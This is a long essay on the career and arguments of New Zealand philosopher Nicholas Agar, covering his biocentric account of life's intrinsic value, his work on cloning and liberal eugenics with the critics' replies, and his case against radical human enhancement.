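# Nicholas Agar: the career and work of a philosopher of enhancement and technology

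## Education, university posts and Life's Intrinsic Value (to 2001)

Nicholas Agar (born 1965) is a New Zealand moral philosopher who writes about the ethics of technological change, especially technologies that might alter human beings. His books include *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), a qualified defence of parents' freedom to choose some of their children's genes, and *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019), on work and automation. His first book, however, *Life's Intrinsic Value* (2001), is about whether plants, microbes and other living things matter morally even if they feel nothing.

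Agar took a bachelor's degree at the University of Auckland, a master's at Victoria University of Wellington and a doctorate in philosophy of mind at the Australian National University. He received the doctorate in 1996, according to his profile at The Conversation, and the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Nicholas Agar* gives the same year for the start of his teaching at Victoria. He was a lecturer there when his first book came out and later became professor of ethics. While at Victoria, he also held a visiting professorship at Carnegie Mellon University's Australian campus, according to his contributor's page at *Diplomatic Courier*. He has taught at the University of Waikato since 2022. Many online profiles still place him at Victoria, but Waikato's 2026 staff list has him among its philosophy professors, and he gives his title on his website as Professor of Ethics.

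### Frogs, functions and genes

Agar's early papers are in the philosophy of mind and of biology. One of their subjects is mental content, or what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why this thought is about blossoms and not about the sun shining or pigs flying. Teleological theories try to explain this by biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is how earlier hearts kept their owners alive. On these theories, the content of a state in an animal's brain likewise depends at least partly on the function of that state or of the system around it.

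Frogs are the standard test case. A frog shoots out its tongue at flies, and also at pellets and other small dark things that move across its view. The brain state that triggers the tongue might represent a fly, or food, or just something small, dark and moving. The choice matters because a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake only if the state represents a fly or food. Evolutionary history does not obviously settle which of the three it represents. Where frogs evolved, the small dark moving things were mostly flies and the flies were food, so whatever favoured catching one favoured catching the others.

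The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1990. Agar's "What Do Frogs Really Believe?", one of many attempts to answer it, appeared in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 1993, three years before the date given for his doctorate. "Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things", a later paper on the same puzzle, lists Agar's paper with a dozen others and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing.

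Agar turned to function in genetics in *Teleology and Genes* (1996), published in *Biology and Philosophy*. The paper's references come from two debates, one over what a function is and the other over whether selection works for the benefit of organisms or of genes. On the first, Agar cites Karen Neander, who holds that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. On the second, he cites papers and books by Richard Dawkins, which describe genes as replicators and organisms as the vehicles that carry them.

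Work of this kind gave Agar a way to assign goals to a creature without first asking whether it feels anything. It also raised a difficulty, because goals that come from natural selection might belong to the genes and not to the plant or animal that carries them. He brought both the approach and the difficulty to his work in ethics. In "Valuing Species and Valuing Individuals" (*Environmental Ethics*, 1995), he based the worth of individual organisms on their "representational goals". In "Biocentrism and the Concept of Life" (*Ethics*, 1997), he examined what "life" must mean if being alive is to matter morally.

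### The argument of *Life's Intrinsic Value*

Environmental ethics became a sub-discipline of philosophy in the early 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*. Much of the debate in the field concerns intrinsic value, the value a thing has apart from its usefulness or appeal to anyone else. Someone who thinks that only humans have intrinsic value can still object to clearing a forest on the grounds that people need or like it, but that objection fails if they do neither.

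In *Life's Intrinsic Value*, Agar (2001) defends biocentrism, the view that every living thing has intrinsic value, whether or not it is sentient. His opening examples are the long-nosed elephant fish and bacteriophage T4, a virus that infects bacteria. He holds that both are valuable in their own right because they are alive. A review of John Basl's *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists biocentrism as one of four views on what has intrinsic value. Anthropocentrists confine it to humans, while sentientists, of whom Peter Singer is the best known, extend it to every being that can feel, for instance, pleasure or pain. Holists go further than biocentrists and include collections such as species and ecosystems.

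Agar starts from what he calls the psychological view of intrinsic value, on which people matter because of their minds. Ethics based on persons and ethics based on sentient animals both fit this view. He keeps the premise that human minds have value and asks what sort of thing a mind is in biological terms.

He needs this detour because no list of facts about roots and cells entails that a tree matters. One familiar response, which Agar discusses as ethical extensionism, is to take a feature that already counts in people and look for it elsewhere. Singer extended concern about suffering from humans to other animals in this way. But this approach covers only things that have the feature, and few people believe that trees suffer.

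Agar therefore lets science revise the feature itself. People sort the world with everyday or "folk" categories, which are often rough versions of categories that scientists later draw more exactly. The old category of fish, for instance, included whales, so it overlapped with the biologist's category without matching it. "Preference" is a folk category too. Its clearest cases are human wants, which come with reasoning and feeling, but biologists can describe a wider category of internal states whose function is to steer an organism towards some things and away from others. Agar holds that such categories can overlap descriptively or metaphysically (roughly, in how people describe their members or in what the members really are). He combines the two kinds of overlap to argue that value people already recognise in the narrower category extends to the wider one. According to the publisher's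 summary, Agar argues that science, having removed humans from the centre of the physical universe, now challenges their claim to be the only occupants of the moral centre.

Agar calls the members of the wider category biopreferences. A biopreference is a goal that an observer attributes to an organism on the basis of its behaviour, structure and evolutionary history, without assuming that it feels anything. Agar wants all three kinds of evidence because behaviour alone would admit too much, such as a river that reliably runs to the sea. Structure limits the category to things with parts that produce the behaviour. History then determines what those parts are for, just as the history of hearts makes pumping blood, rather than making a sound, the function of a heart.

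Agar treats the word "life" in the same way. Biologists have no agreed definition of it, and the usual candidates are of little use in ethics. It is hard to see, for example, why metabolism as such should matter morally. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) describes the same gap in the current scientific debate. An organised state with energy and matter constantly flowing through it could be an organism or a hurricane, and some scientists now add that only living things have goals. Agar had made a similar choice for moral purposes. On his "morally specialized" account of life, the beings that count are the "representationally alive", those whose movements can be explained by internal states with biological functions. A bacterium that swims towards sugar would be a simple case.

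A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. If natural selection sets the salmon's goals, its death seems to serve those goals, to the benefit of its genes. Agar discusses this "threat of genic selectionism" at length and distinguishes goals directed at the genes from goals directed at the organism itself. Without this distinction, he would have shown only that something in a living thing has goals, not that the living thing itself does.

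In his best-known example, from *Practical Ethics*, Singer considers a dam that would flood a valley. He argues that there is nothing it is like to be a tree dying because water has covered its roots, and concludes that the tree has no interests to weigh. Its death is a loss to the people who enjoyed it and the animals that lived in it, but not to the tree itself.

On Agar's account, a tree's biopreferences depend on what it does, how it is made and how it evolved. Its roots grow through the soil towards water, and its shoots grow towards light. The roots take in oxygen as well as water, and flooded soil starves them of oxygen. Trees with roots that did these jobs well left more descendants than trees with roots that did them badly. The tree therefore has biopreferences for air at its roots and for staying alive, and the flood defeats them. This is bad for the tree even if no person ever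 saw it and no bird nested there. A boulder under the same water has lost nothing, because it had no goals. Agar can still approve the dam. If it supplies a city with power, the gain may well outweigh the loss of a great many trees, but the builders have to justify that loss.

How serious the loss is depends on how the organism ranks. According to the book's abstract, Agar proposes "a new hierarchy" of living organisms, so he does not value all life equally. The overlap argument suggests how such a ranking could arise, since overlap comes in degrees. A chimpanzee's goals are much like human preferences and a virus's goals hardly resemble them, so one would expect the chimpanzee to inherit far more of the value. Agar also discusses how sentience relates to goals, and he can allow that sentience adds to a creature's moral importance without being necessary for it.

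Species and ecosystems pose a problem for any ethic of this type. Conservationists care more about the last few members of a rare plant species than about the same number of dandelions, yet a rare plant has no more goals than a dandelion. They also kill goats and rats to save native plants. Holists can readily justify this because they hold that species and ecosystems have value of their own. Agar concedes that individualism has shortcomings here but stays with it. On his view, species and wetlands have no biopreferences. They matter through the organisms in them, whose lives and life cycles depend on others of their kind and on their surroundings. He had argued in the 1995 article that this approach supports a species-preservation ethic broad enough to satisfy most conservationists. Its defence of rare species is less direct than the holist's, and the case for preserving any given species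 depends on how its loss would affect individual organisms.

### Objections, and Agar's view in 2022

*Life's Intrinsic Value* was reviewed in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* in 2002 and in *Environmental Ethics* in 2003, the latter by Gary Varner, who had also defended a biocentric ethic of individuals. The book has kept a small but steady readership, and philosophers writing on extinction still cite it. Michael Livermore, who teaches it in his environmental law class at the University of Virginia, interviewed Agar for his podcast *Free Range* in February 2022. Livermore described the book as one of the leading biocentric accounts of environmental ethics and summarised its argument from biopreferences, and Agar endorsed the summary. The transcript (UVA Law, 2022) is the fullest record of what Agar thought of the book two decades later.

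The most basic objection is that a goal nobody feels cannot be a source of value. *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings*, by the advocacy group Animal Ethics, argues that keeping a tree alive may be good, but that it does not follow that the tree has a good of its own. On this view, only sentience can give it one. The disagreement with Agar is about what makes human preferences matter. If they matter because they are goals, and a person's life goes worse when her goals fail, then the tree shares some of what makes them matter. But if they matter because success and failure feel like something, then the likeness Agar has found between people and trees is real but is not the one that gives value. The overlap between the two categories cannot decide this alone, since two things may share many features without sharing the valuable one.

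Singer's view that only sentient beings have interests is also open to challenge. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a centre for practical ethics, points out that this view goes with a theory of well-being on which a life goes well or badly through pleasure and pain, and that few specialists now hold that theory. On a perfectionist view such as Aristotle's, some non-sentient living things would also have interests. This leaves Agar's position open but doesn't establish it. In the UVA Law interview, Agar calls his own attempt to explain the value of non-sentient life a conjecture. He is firmest in defending the decision to question the restriction to sentient beings and persons.

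A second doubt is whether organisms literally have goals. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Samir Okasha asks whether statements attributing goals to organisms are literally true, and if not, whether they reflect a human bias that scientists should drop or a useful rule of thumb. Agar needs them to be literally true. If attributing goals to a tree is only a convenient way to predict its growth, the flood doesn't frustrate any goal the tree actually has. The frog puzzle also applies to biopreferences, which must be preferences for something. If evolutionary history does not settle whether a frog is after flies or small dark moving things, it will sometimes be unclear what would satisfy the frog's biopreference. This hardly matters for a tree deprived of oxygen, because it fails to achieve its goals on any plausible reading of them. It would matter more when two organisms' goals conflict and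 someone has to judge how badly each has fared.

Critics also complain that biocentrists fail to distinguish the life they value from the things they leave out, an objection Sterba (1998) lists as standard in *A Biocentrist Strikes Back*. Agar has a better reply than most, since his test includes an evolutionary history, which a thermostat lacks. But engineers also keep designs that work and discard those that do not. Basl, whose book argues at length against biocentrism, contends that an account of function broad enough to give plants a good of their own will also give one to artefacts.

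Taylor's *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983) replied to a critic who charged, among other things, that his version of biocentrism made killing insects and wildflowers as bad as killing humans. Agar's ranking avoids that charge, but conflicts of interest remain. Animal Ethics observes that washing one's hands or putting alcohol on a wound destroys an enormous number of microorganisms, so anyone who counts them will face such conflicts endlessly. Even if each bacterium had only a tiny value, the bacteria on a pair of hands might add up to a significant total. Agar takes up this difficulty in his last chapter, "An Impossible Ethic?", where he considers whether a person could actually follow an ethic that judges acts by their consequences for everything alive, and whether such an ethic leaves room for human lives.

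In *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*, Carter (2005) proposes treating the claims of humans, animals, living things and ecosystems as separate values and trading them off with indifference curves, which economists use to show which combinations of goods a chooser would rank equally. He argues that this can in principle give determinate answers. The hard part is drawing the curves, which requires someone to decide, for example, how much moss is worth how much human convenience.

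In the 2022 interview Agar offers no formula. He grants that people can more easily identify what is valuable under an ethic of sentience, though it has trouble with insects, and that his own view creates "a lot of headaches". But he suspects that people often leave living things out of account because counting them would be a nuisance. He calls this the hassle objection and compares it, warning that the analogy may be too provocative, to the attitude of people in rich countries who once did not have to think about lives in poor ones and were annoyed when they did. He is persuasive up to a point, since a duty can be inconvenient and still exist. But his critics worry more that nobody knows how to do the calculations than that doing them is tiresome, and a reply about motives does not address that.

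Agar more or less concedes this. When asked what he would withdraw, he names the later chapters. He thought he had done the hard philosophical work of showing that "the merely alive count for something", and felt he then had to pronounce on headline issues such as which species to save. "I wanted to prove my relevance", he says. He is still thinking about those questions, he adds, but he does not say which conclusions he would drop. The book's last chapters cover species, ecosystems and the practicability of the ethic, and are where a reader would look for guidance on a dam or a cull.

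Agar keeps the central claim and defends it against Singer more sharply than he defends anything else. He admires Singer's account of what factory farming does to animals, but objects when Singer uses the same test, whether something can feel, to dismiss trees. Agar thinks Singer does this much more hastily. Livermore asks whether it is a larger moral mistake to equate the death of a tree with the erosion of a rock or to believe that a spirit lives in the tree. Agar agrees with the suggestion that the first mistake is larger. He thinks people who saw spirits in moss and trees were wrong about how the world works but were responding to a real moral difference between moss and stone. An anthropocentrist who treats moss like a slab of concrete, or like an iPhone that matters if its owner is fond of it, makes life simpler by ignoring that difference.

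Agar is relaxed about how other people justify protecting nature. Livermore has written sceptically about legal rights for rivers and landscapes. Agar comes from a utilitarian tradition with little use for rights, but he likes that a lawyer can turn a right into a legal protection. He does not share Māori beliefs about trees and expects he would stay perplexed if someone explained them, but he notes that the people who held them kept trees safe from "the destructive impulses of the market".

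## Cloning and liberal eugenics (1998–2004)

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, and people soon asked whether someone would clone a human being. In March 2001 two doctors, Panayiotis Zavos and Severino Antinori, announced that they would try, in order to help infertile couples. According to Prospect's *The moral clone* (2001), the *Daily Telegraph* called the pair "criminals" and the Pope condemned their work as "abhorrent". Evers (1999), in *The Identity of Clones*, traced a common worry about cloning to the belief that it produces identical individuals, which she called a fundamental misunderstanding.

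Agar attacked genetic determinism, the mistaken belief that genes alone fix a person's identity and character, in "Liberal Eugenics", published in *Public Affairs Quarterly* in April 1998 and later in Spanish as *Eugenesia liberal* (2012). He points out that a clone of Alexander the Great would not be a copy of Alexander, because many of the clone's genes would act differently unless someone also recreated the womb of Alexander's mother and the Macedonia of the fourth century BC. Agar expects a clone to resemble the original more closely than children resemble their parents, but less closely than identical twins raised together resemble each other.

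### What *Perfect Copy* told its readers

Agar wrote *Perfect Copy* (2002) for people with no background in genetics. In a university press release, which Scoop published as *GE debate dangerously polarised, says Vic lecturer*, he said that people were right to see serious moral issues in cloning, but that many were judging them "in ignorance of the relevant science". He did not want to leave the decision to scientists, who may know best how to make a clone but know no better than anyone else whether a society should have clones. The book also describes some of the odder people involved, including the founder of the Raelians, who says that four-foot aliens told him to clone humans.

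To clone an animal, a scientist puts the genetic material of an adult cell into an egg that has lost its own. The adult cell has switched off many of the genes an embryo needs. According to O'Brien's (2005) review of the book, *Perfect Copy*, Agar explains that a lot can go wrong in switching them back on. He also explains that Dolly was less of a clone than an identical twin is, because her nuclear DNA came from the sheep that the scientists copied, but her mitochondrial DNA, a small separate set of genes, came from the sheep that supplied the egg.

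Genetic determinism misleads people on both sides of the cloning debate. Some enthusiasts hoped that cloning would let them live forever, an idea that O'Brien thinks Agar demolishes. A rich man who clones himself at seventy will still die, and the baby will have none of his memories. Opponents make the same mistake when they fear that a clone could never be an individual. Resnik and Vorhaus (2006), in *Genetic modification and genetic determinism*, find this mistake in a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which called genetic uniqueness an important source of people's sense of who they are. They reply that identical twins lack that uniqueness but still differ significantly in body and behaviour.

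Agar's paper "Cloning and Identity" (2003) complicates this picture. Critics had alleged that a clone's identity would be so compromised that the clone could hardly live a worthwhile life. Agar draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. Agar argues that, on this view, the original person may under certain circumstances survive to some degree in the clone, so the critics are partly right about identity. But he thinks this should reassure them, because the prospect of surviving in a clone ought to help protect against misuse of the technology. Presumably people would be less willing to mistreat someone in whom they expected partly to survive. The paper gives some comfort to people who hope to survive death through cloning, but it is compatible with the popular book, since partial survival falls well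 short of being the same person.

His practical worry about cloning was the suffering it caused. In 2002 the NZ Herald asked him about AgResearch, a New Zealand research institute that had cloned ten calves from a prize cow. Only about 6 per cent of its cloned embryos lived to weaning, and three of the ten calves had since died. Agar spoke of "a huge quantity of suffering" in the cloning of mammals, though he called himself "more of a technology optimist than a technology pessimist". In line with *Life's Intrinsic Value*, he held that a cow has value in its own right, and that experimenters must take this into account, but that it does not rule out every experiment. Jeanette Fitzsimons, co-leader of the Green Party, saw the same evidence of genetic defects as a reason to ban cloning completely.

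Agar proposes what he calls a welfare test for human cloning. We have a duty not to create a person who is likely to have "a life that is worse than no life at all". The standard is low, since a clone with a painful but just bearable life would meet it. O'Brien reports that Agar had no objection in principle to cloning for infertile couples but considered the technology of the time far too poor. He was more favourable to therapeutic cloning, which aims to grow replacement tissue such as nerve cells. He told the Herald that the moral objections to it "are bad ones", though he granted that it would first require more animal suffering.

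In the book, Agar notes that some strong supporters of abortion would also allow the killing of newborn babies, because they don't consider them people yet. He argues that someone with this view could justify producing a cloned human, since most defects could be dealt with by destroying the clone when they were detected. O'Brien objects that most people are horrified by the killing of newborns and so will reject any argument that depends on it.

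### Capacities and life plans

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock through heredity. Governments in Europe and America later decided which people were fit to reproduce, and in some places sterilised the others. In the 1998 article Agar proposes a liberal version, in which the state stays neutral about what makes a good life and parents choose enhancements for their children by their own values. He also had to say where that freedom ends. James Watson, a former head of the Human Genome Project, had said in 1997 that if scientists found a gene for homosexuality, a woman who did not want a homosexual child should be free to avoid having one. Agar wanted tighter limits than that, but he could not base them on an official view of the good life without returning to the old eugenics.

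Leaving everything to parents has a danger too. In a prejudiced society, loving parents might choose not to have a gay child or a girl because they think the child would have a harder life. If enough of them did so, whole ways of living could disappear without any government order. It would also be difficult to name a victim, because the people who would have lived those lives would never exist.

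Agar's solution depends on a distinction between capacities, such as strength and intelligence, and life plans. A life plan is a person's own sense of what matters and how to pursue it. Agar thinks that geneticists may learn to alter some capacities but will never be able to engineer a life plan, because a person forms one by deciding that some things matter more than others. Tiny events can sway that decision, and five minutes of a television medical drama may lead someone to become a doctor. A small child who loves the outdoors may end up guiding rafting trips, writing environmental policy or fighting forest fires, and each needs different abilities.

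Parents who choose genes before birth therefore cannot know which life they are equipping a child for. Agar adapts a principle from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they help everyone, and the worst-off above all. As quoted in *Liberalism and Eugenics* (Sparrow 2010), Agar's version requires a genetic change to be one that "improves prospects associated with all possible life plans", especially the plan with the worst prospects. Adding height to make a child a basketball player fails this test, because the child may want to be a jockey. Resistance to influenza probably passes. Raising intelligence should help in any life if it is a single general ability, but Agar advises caution if there are several intelligences that can interfere with one another, as the psychologist Howard Gardner suggests.

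### Moral images of therapy, nature and nurture

Agar expanded the article into *Liberal Eugenics: In Defence of Human Enhancement* (2004). In it he assesses genetic choices using what he calls moral images, rather than a single ethical theory. A moral image is a familiar practice that resembles a new one and about which people already have confident moral reactions. Consistency then requires them to react to the new practice in the same way. The book has a chapter each on therapy, nature and nurture.

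For most of the book he also assumes that the technology works and is safe, an assumption he calls pragmatic optimism, so that he can separate the moral questions from the technical ones. Stewart, in his 2006 review of *Liberal Eugenics*, objects that nobody could reach that safe future without experiments on human embryos, which raise moral questions too. In his last chapter, Agar argues that some unscrupulous scientists will do the research anyway, and that others may then use the results even though nobody could have justified obtaining them. Stewart compares this with using Nazi data on hypothermia. Agar answers that the enhancement researchers, unlike the Nazis, will care about their subjects. Stewart doubts that they all will, and adds that good intentions would not settle the matter.

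Agar rejects therapy as an image for enhancement. People generally think that parents should have a sick child treated and that the state should help them do it. If enhancement counted as therapy, parents would have a duty to enhance their children and would lose the choice that Agar wants to protect. He accepts such duties for preventing and treating disease but not for making healthy children "better than well". His position therefore relies more on the distinction between disease and enhancement than it did in 1998, when he sided with critics who doubted that "disease" was a clear enough notion to carry moral weight. But the earlier article offers a way to justify the distinction. Serious impairments block a wide range of life plans, so removing them usually matters more than adding an advantage.

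Some transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, think that Agar asks too little of parents. BLTC's *Liberal Eugenics?* argues that if parents could choose genes for lasting happiness, they would harm a child by passing on genes for anxiety and depression. Agar's book contains an answer. He writes that others might describe a character that a geneticist calls anxious and hostile as "cautious, sombre, sceptical and intolerant of fools", and that many people with such characters lead worthwhile lives. This is convincing for a gloomy temperament but less so for severe depression, which Agar could in any case classify as a disease and so include under the duties of therapy.

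Agar defends genetic engineering with an appeal to nature, which its opponents often use against it. He writes that if parents may leave a genetic arrangement unchanged in their future children, they are "also permitted to introduce it". On this principle, parents may choose blue eyes because nobody thinks they must change the genes of a blue-eyed embryo. His principle for nurture is that if parents may produce certain traits through their children's surroundings, they may also produce them "by modifying their genomes". He supports this second principle by arguing that genes and upbringing both alter the probability of a trait, and neither determines what a person will do with it.

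Suppose two couples each want a child who learns quickly. One couple pays for a good school and a patient tutor. The other adds to an embryo an extra copy of NR2B, a gene involved in learning and memory, using a procedure as safe as Agar optimistically assumes. At eighteen the two children are equally good at learning, and either could still become a lawyer, a gardener or a monk. Hardly anyone would say the first couple did wrong, so by the nurture principle the second couple did nothing wrong either. The nature principle leads to the same conclusion, because some children are born with this ability and no one thinks their parents should have removed it.

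The parity between upbringing and genetic change also limits what parents may do. Parents who drill a child at the piano for six hours a day may leave her fit only for a career she doesn't want, and a genetic change designed to produce a pianist at the expense of everything else would be wrong for the same reason.

Even if the results at eighteen are equal, the first couple can see that their daughter hates her lessons and let her stop, while the second couple made their choice before there was a child to observe. Agar had drawn attention to this difference in 1998, writing that good parents adjust schooling to the plans a child begins to show, but genetic engineers must act without knowing them. He treated this as a reason to limit genetic changes to those useful in almost any life, and the nurture principle is much more plausible with that limit.

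In the 2004 book, Agar argues that parents' choices must not reduce the child's "real freedom". He imagines parents in a strict religious sect who want to lower their child's intelligence so that he will be more likely to accept their narrow views. The usual liberal rule, that people may do as they like if they harm no one else, is hard to apply here because the child does not yet exist and it is unclear what would count as harming him. According to Michael Hauskeller's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar holds that lowering a child's IQ does not necessarily reduce real freedom, but deliberately creating a deaf child does, even if the child will live with deaf parents in a deaf community. Hauskeller complains that the meaning of "real freedom" is unclear. Agar's two judgments support this complaint, since low intelligence would seem to rule out at least as many ways of living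 as deafness does.

### Habermas, Hauskeller and Sparrow

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), worries about how designed children would understand themselves. A young woman who learns that her parents chose her genes may feel that she is not the sole author of her life, and that she can never be the equal of the people who designed her. She can argue with her parents about how they raised her, but she can't contest her genes in the same way. Agar replies that early social influences can be just as hard to contest as genes, and that a person can defy her parents' plans in either case. This reply extends Habermas's worry to some kinds of upbringing without showing that the worry is mistaken, and a critic could conclude that parents should shape their children less, whether through genes or upbringing.

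Stewart doubts the method itself. Moral images look to him like ordinary arguments from analogy, and anyone can question whether two practices are alike in the ways that matter. He says Agar does not explain what makes his method different, although the central chapters depend on the method.

Hauskeller finds a contradiction in the book's conclusions. Agar would forbid parents to choose a lighter skin or a heterosexual orientation to spare a child from racism or homophobia. He admits the suffering is real, but he thinks a biological remedy would draw attention away from the bigotry that causes it. But nobody thinks parents must alter an embryo that will have light skin, so under the nature principle they should be free to choose light skin. Hauskeller adds that if the argument about distraction works here, it also works against enhancement in general, because a society that can engineer clever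 children may stop caring whether less clever people can live well. The philosopher Russell Blackford also notes that Agar opposes selecting sexuality because of the social effects, not because selection would harm the child.

Agar could repair the contradiction by restating the nature principle as a presumption, which serious social harm could override. He would then have to say how much harm is enough, and the principle would settle fewer cases.

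Hauskeller also objects to Agar's treatment of risk. Agar argues against a strict precautionary approach because the benefits of enhancement could grow over many generations until they rival the disasters that opponents imagine. Hauskeller asks how Agar can count these as benefits if he takes no view of what makes a human life better. Agar would need such a view to weigh the benefits against the risks, but it would also give him a reason to encourage or even compel parents to enhance. Agar does not appear to have answered the review in print. The 1998 article could supply a partial answer, since resistance to disease is a benefit on almost any view of a good life, but that answer would support far fewer enhancements than the book defends.

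Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, makes the point about neutrality most forcefully. He concentrates on the 1998 article, where he thinks the philosophical basis of the position is clearer. He doubts that any enhancement could improve every possible life. Better hearing may disadvantage someone who wants to belong fully to Deaf culture, the community built around signed languages. Even perfect health may hinder a person who, like Mother Teresa, finds meaning in fortitude and sacrifice.

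Sparrow also asks why the rule should cover only deliberate changes. If it is wrong to give a child genes that suit one life and hinder the rest, leaving such genes in place looks equally wrong, and parents might have to level out natural talents. Agar had foreseen this objection in 1998, using the young Mozart as his example, and answered that parents may leave a natural gift alone. In correspondence with Sparrow, he added that parents owe a child only a basic minimum of genetic goods, as they owe a basic education, and that anything above it is optional. Sparrow replies that this differs from the article's rule, because a child could reach the minimum and still have genes that suit some lives very badly.

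Sparrow concludes that liberal eugenicists face a dilemma. If parents decide, their ideas of a good life will shape the next generation. Their choices may also converge, because parents influence one another and respond to the same prejudices. He foresees a society that might be overwhelmingly white, blond, blue-eyed and heterosexual. If the state intervenes to protect children from their parents' choices, officials will have to judge which kinds of life are worth keeping open to them, much as the old eugenicists did. Sparrow thinks liberals should accept the first option and admit that public opinion and the market will then take over the state's former role in eugenics.

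Agar's ban on selecting for skin colour and sexuality partly answers the fear of uniformity, but it creates the inconsistency that Hauskeller found. Agar's reply about a basic minimum also reduces what the state has to judge, since agreeing on what every child needs is easier than ranking all possible lives. But somebody still has to set the minimum, and the case of deafness shows how quickly people disagree about it. Sparrow overstates the likeness to past eugenics, because a state that forbids a few genetic choices is doing something far less terrible than one that sterilises its citizens. He is right, however, that Agar cannot have both limits on parents and a state with no view about good lives. Van Camp (2014), in *How Liberal is (the Liberal Critique of) a Liberal Eugenics?*, argues that liberal defenders and liberal critics of enhancement both end up violating liberal principles.

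### Keeping the word "eugenics"

Agar kept Galton's word "eugenics", which many philosophers who support genetic choice avoid in favor of "genetic enhancement". In *Why We Should Defend Gene Editing as Eugenics*, Agar (2018) distinguishes morally wrong practices, which people should simply condemn, from morally problematic ones, which mix good and bad and call for solutions. He places eugenics in the second group and considers some uses of preimplantation genetic diagnosis (testing embryos before choosing one to implant) morally good. He argues that using the word "eugenics" keeps attention on the dangers of choosing future people's genes.

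Agar returned to the subject with five co-authors, including Peter Singer, in *Can 'eugenics' be defended?* (Veit, Anomaly and colleagues, 2021). They wrote it after activists had petitioned against an article by Anomaly that defended eugenics. They illustrate Agar's distinction with slavery, which has no good instances and so is wrong in itself. Eugenics, they say, has good instances but will probably never be free of the risk of repeating authoritarian errors. They argue that anyone who accepts prenatal testing already accepts some kind of eugenics, and that the label cannot settle whether a practice is right. This fits a little awkwardly with Agar's reason for keeping the label, since the word makes people cautious because of the judgement they attach to it.

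Agar also changes his position in the 2018 paper, as he acknowledges in a note. In 1998 and 2004 he began with individual parents and considered the wider population only to find limits on their freedom. Now he makes a healthier population the goal of eugenics, which he calls a closer match to Galton's original idea, and compares eugenic measures with public health campaigns. Such campaigns can do good and still harm people, as critics said of a 2011 campaign in the US state of Georgia that risked stigmatising obese children. The comparison allows for persuasion and regulation without force. But a public health authority has to decide which conditions to reduce, so this version gives up much of the neutrality that set liberal eugenics apart in 1998.

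## The case against radical enhancement (2010–2014)

In *Liberal Eugenics* Agar limited parents' choices to protect the child's freedom and avoid giving in to prejudice. His next book, *Humanity's End: Why We Should Reject Radical Enhancement* (2010), sets a limit on how far anyone should raise human abilities. James, who reviewed it, was intrigued that the same author had written both books. Agar expected a reaction, and he summarised his arguments in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) for a journal whose readers, he noted, included some of radical enhancement's "most imaginative and committed advocates".

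Agar defines radical enhancement as raising significant abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is now possible for people, and moderate enhancement as raising them to levels within or close to that range. According to Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar marked the top of the range with Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A genetic change that made someone as fast as today's elite athletes would be moderate, while one that let her keep up with a cheetah would be radical.

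### Whether Agar changed his mind

Agar calls enhancement a good thing in general, but "one that it's possible to have too much of". This view fits the 2004 book better than the new subtitle suggests. Taken literally, his nature and nurture principles do not extend beyond the human range, since no embryo naturally has genes for a thousand-year life and no school produces a mind a thousand times faster than Einstein's. Agar could therefore oppose radical enhancement without withdrawing either principle.

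He also kept his view that the means of enhancement make no moral difference in principle. In his review of *Truly Human Enhancement*, McBain (2014) lists six common objections to genetic enhancement that Agar rejects in the book, among them that it is less natural, less fair and riskier than improving a child's surroundings. Agar thinks many such objections are really about the degree of enhancement.

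Agar did change other views. Bronstein (2010), reviewing *Humanity's End*, recalls that Agar had earlier denied that enhancement would rob life of meaning, and had seemed to accept that enhanced people would find meaning in harder projects and more complex art. Now, like Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, critics of enhancement whom he had attacked in 2004, he found much to admire in ordinary human life. He apparently no longer thought it likely that posthumans, the beings radical enhancement might produce, would look after people who stayed as they were. He also shifted the burden of proof. In 2004 he had argued against strict precaution, although in his last chapter he asked those who would re-engineer humanity to show how they would limit the harm. In 2010 he made that demand central, requiring radical enhancers to show that his "dark scenarios" could be avoided. He now set a limit on enhancement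 that the earlier book had left open, partly because he had become less optimistic.

### Four transhumanists and a species-relative argument

Agar organises *Humanity's End* around four advocates of radical enhancement. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to move their minds into computers. Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist, wants anti-ageing therapies to reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, defends radical enhancement as moral and rational. The sociologist James Hughes proposes a "democratic transhumanism" in which humans, posthumans and chimpanzees would share rights as persons.

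In reply, Agar asks Hughes how everyone would come to recognise this common personhood, given that people now deny apes any such protection. Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, but Agar sees no evidence for this. He argues against de Grey that people with a thousand years to lose would become too frightened to enjoy them. De Grey has admitted to a fear of driving, which Agar takes as an early sign of this, though Blackford suspects it is a personal quirk.

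Behind these replies is species-relativism, the claim that some experiences and achievements have their value for members of a particular species. Agar is not a cultural relativist, and does not think that moral truth varies from one society to another. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some ways of living that are properly valuable to humans may lack value for members of another species, and the reverse.
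2. Radical enhancement would probably turn people into beings who are no longer human.
3. It would therefore probably cost them much that is valuable to them now, such as their attachments to particular people, in exchange for goods that suit a different kind of being.
4. People deciding what to become should judge by human values, so they have good reason to refuse.

Agar grants that longer lives and greater abilities are "certainly the objects of human desires". The fourth step therefore depends on weighing human values against each other, and he claims that radical enhancement would promote some of them but undermine others too much.

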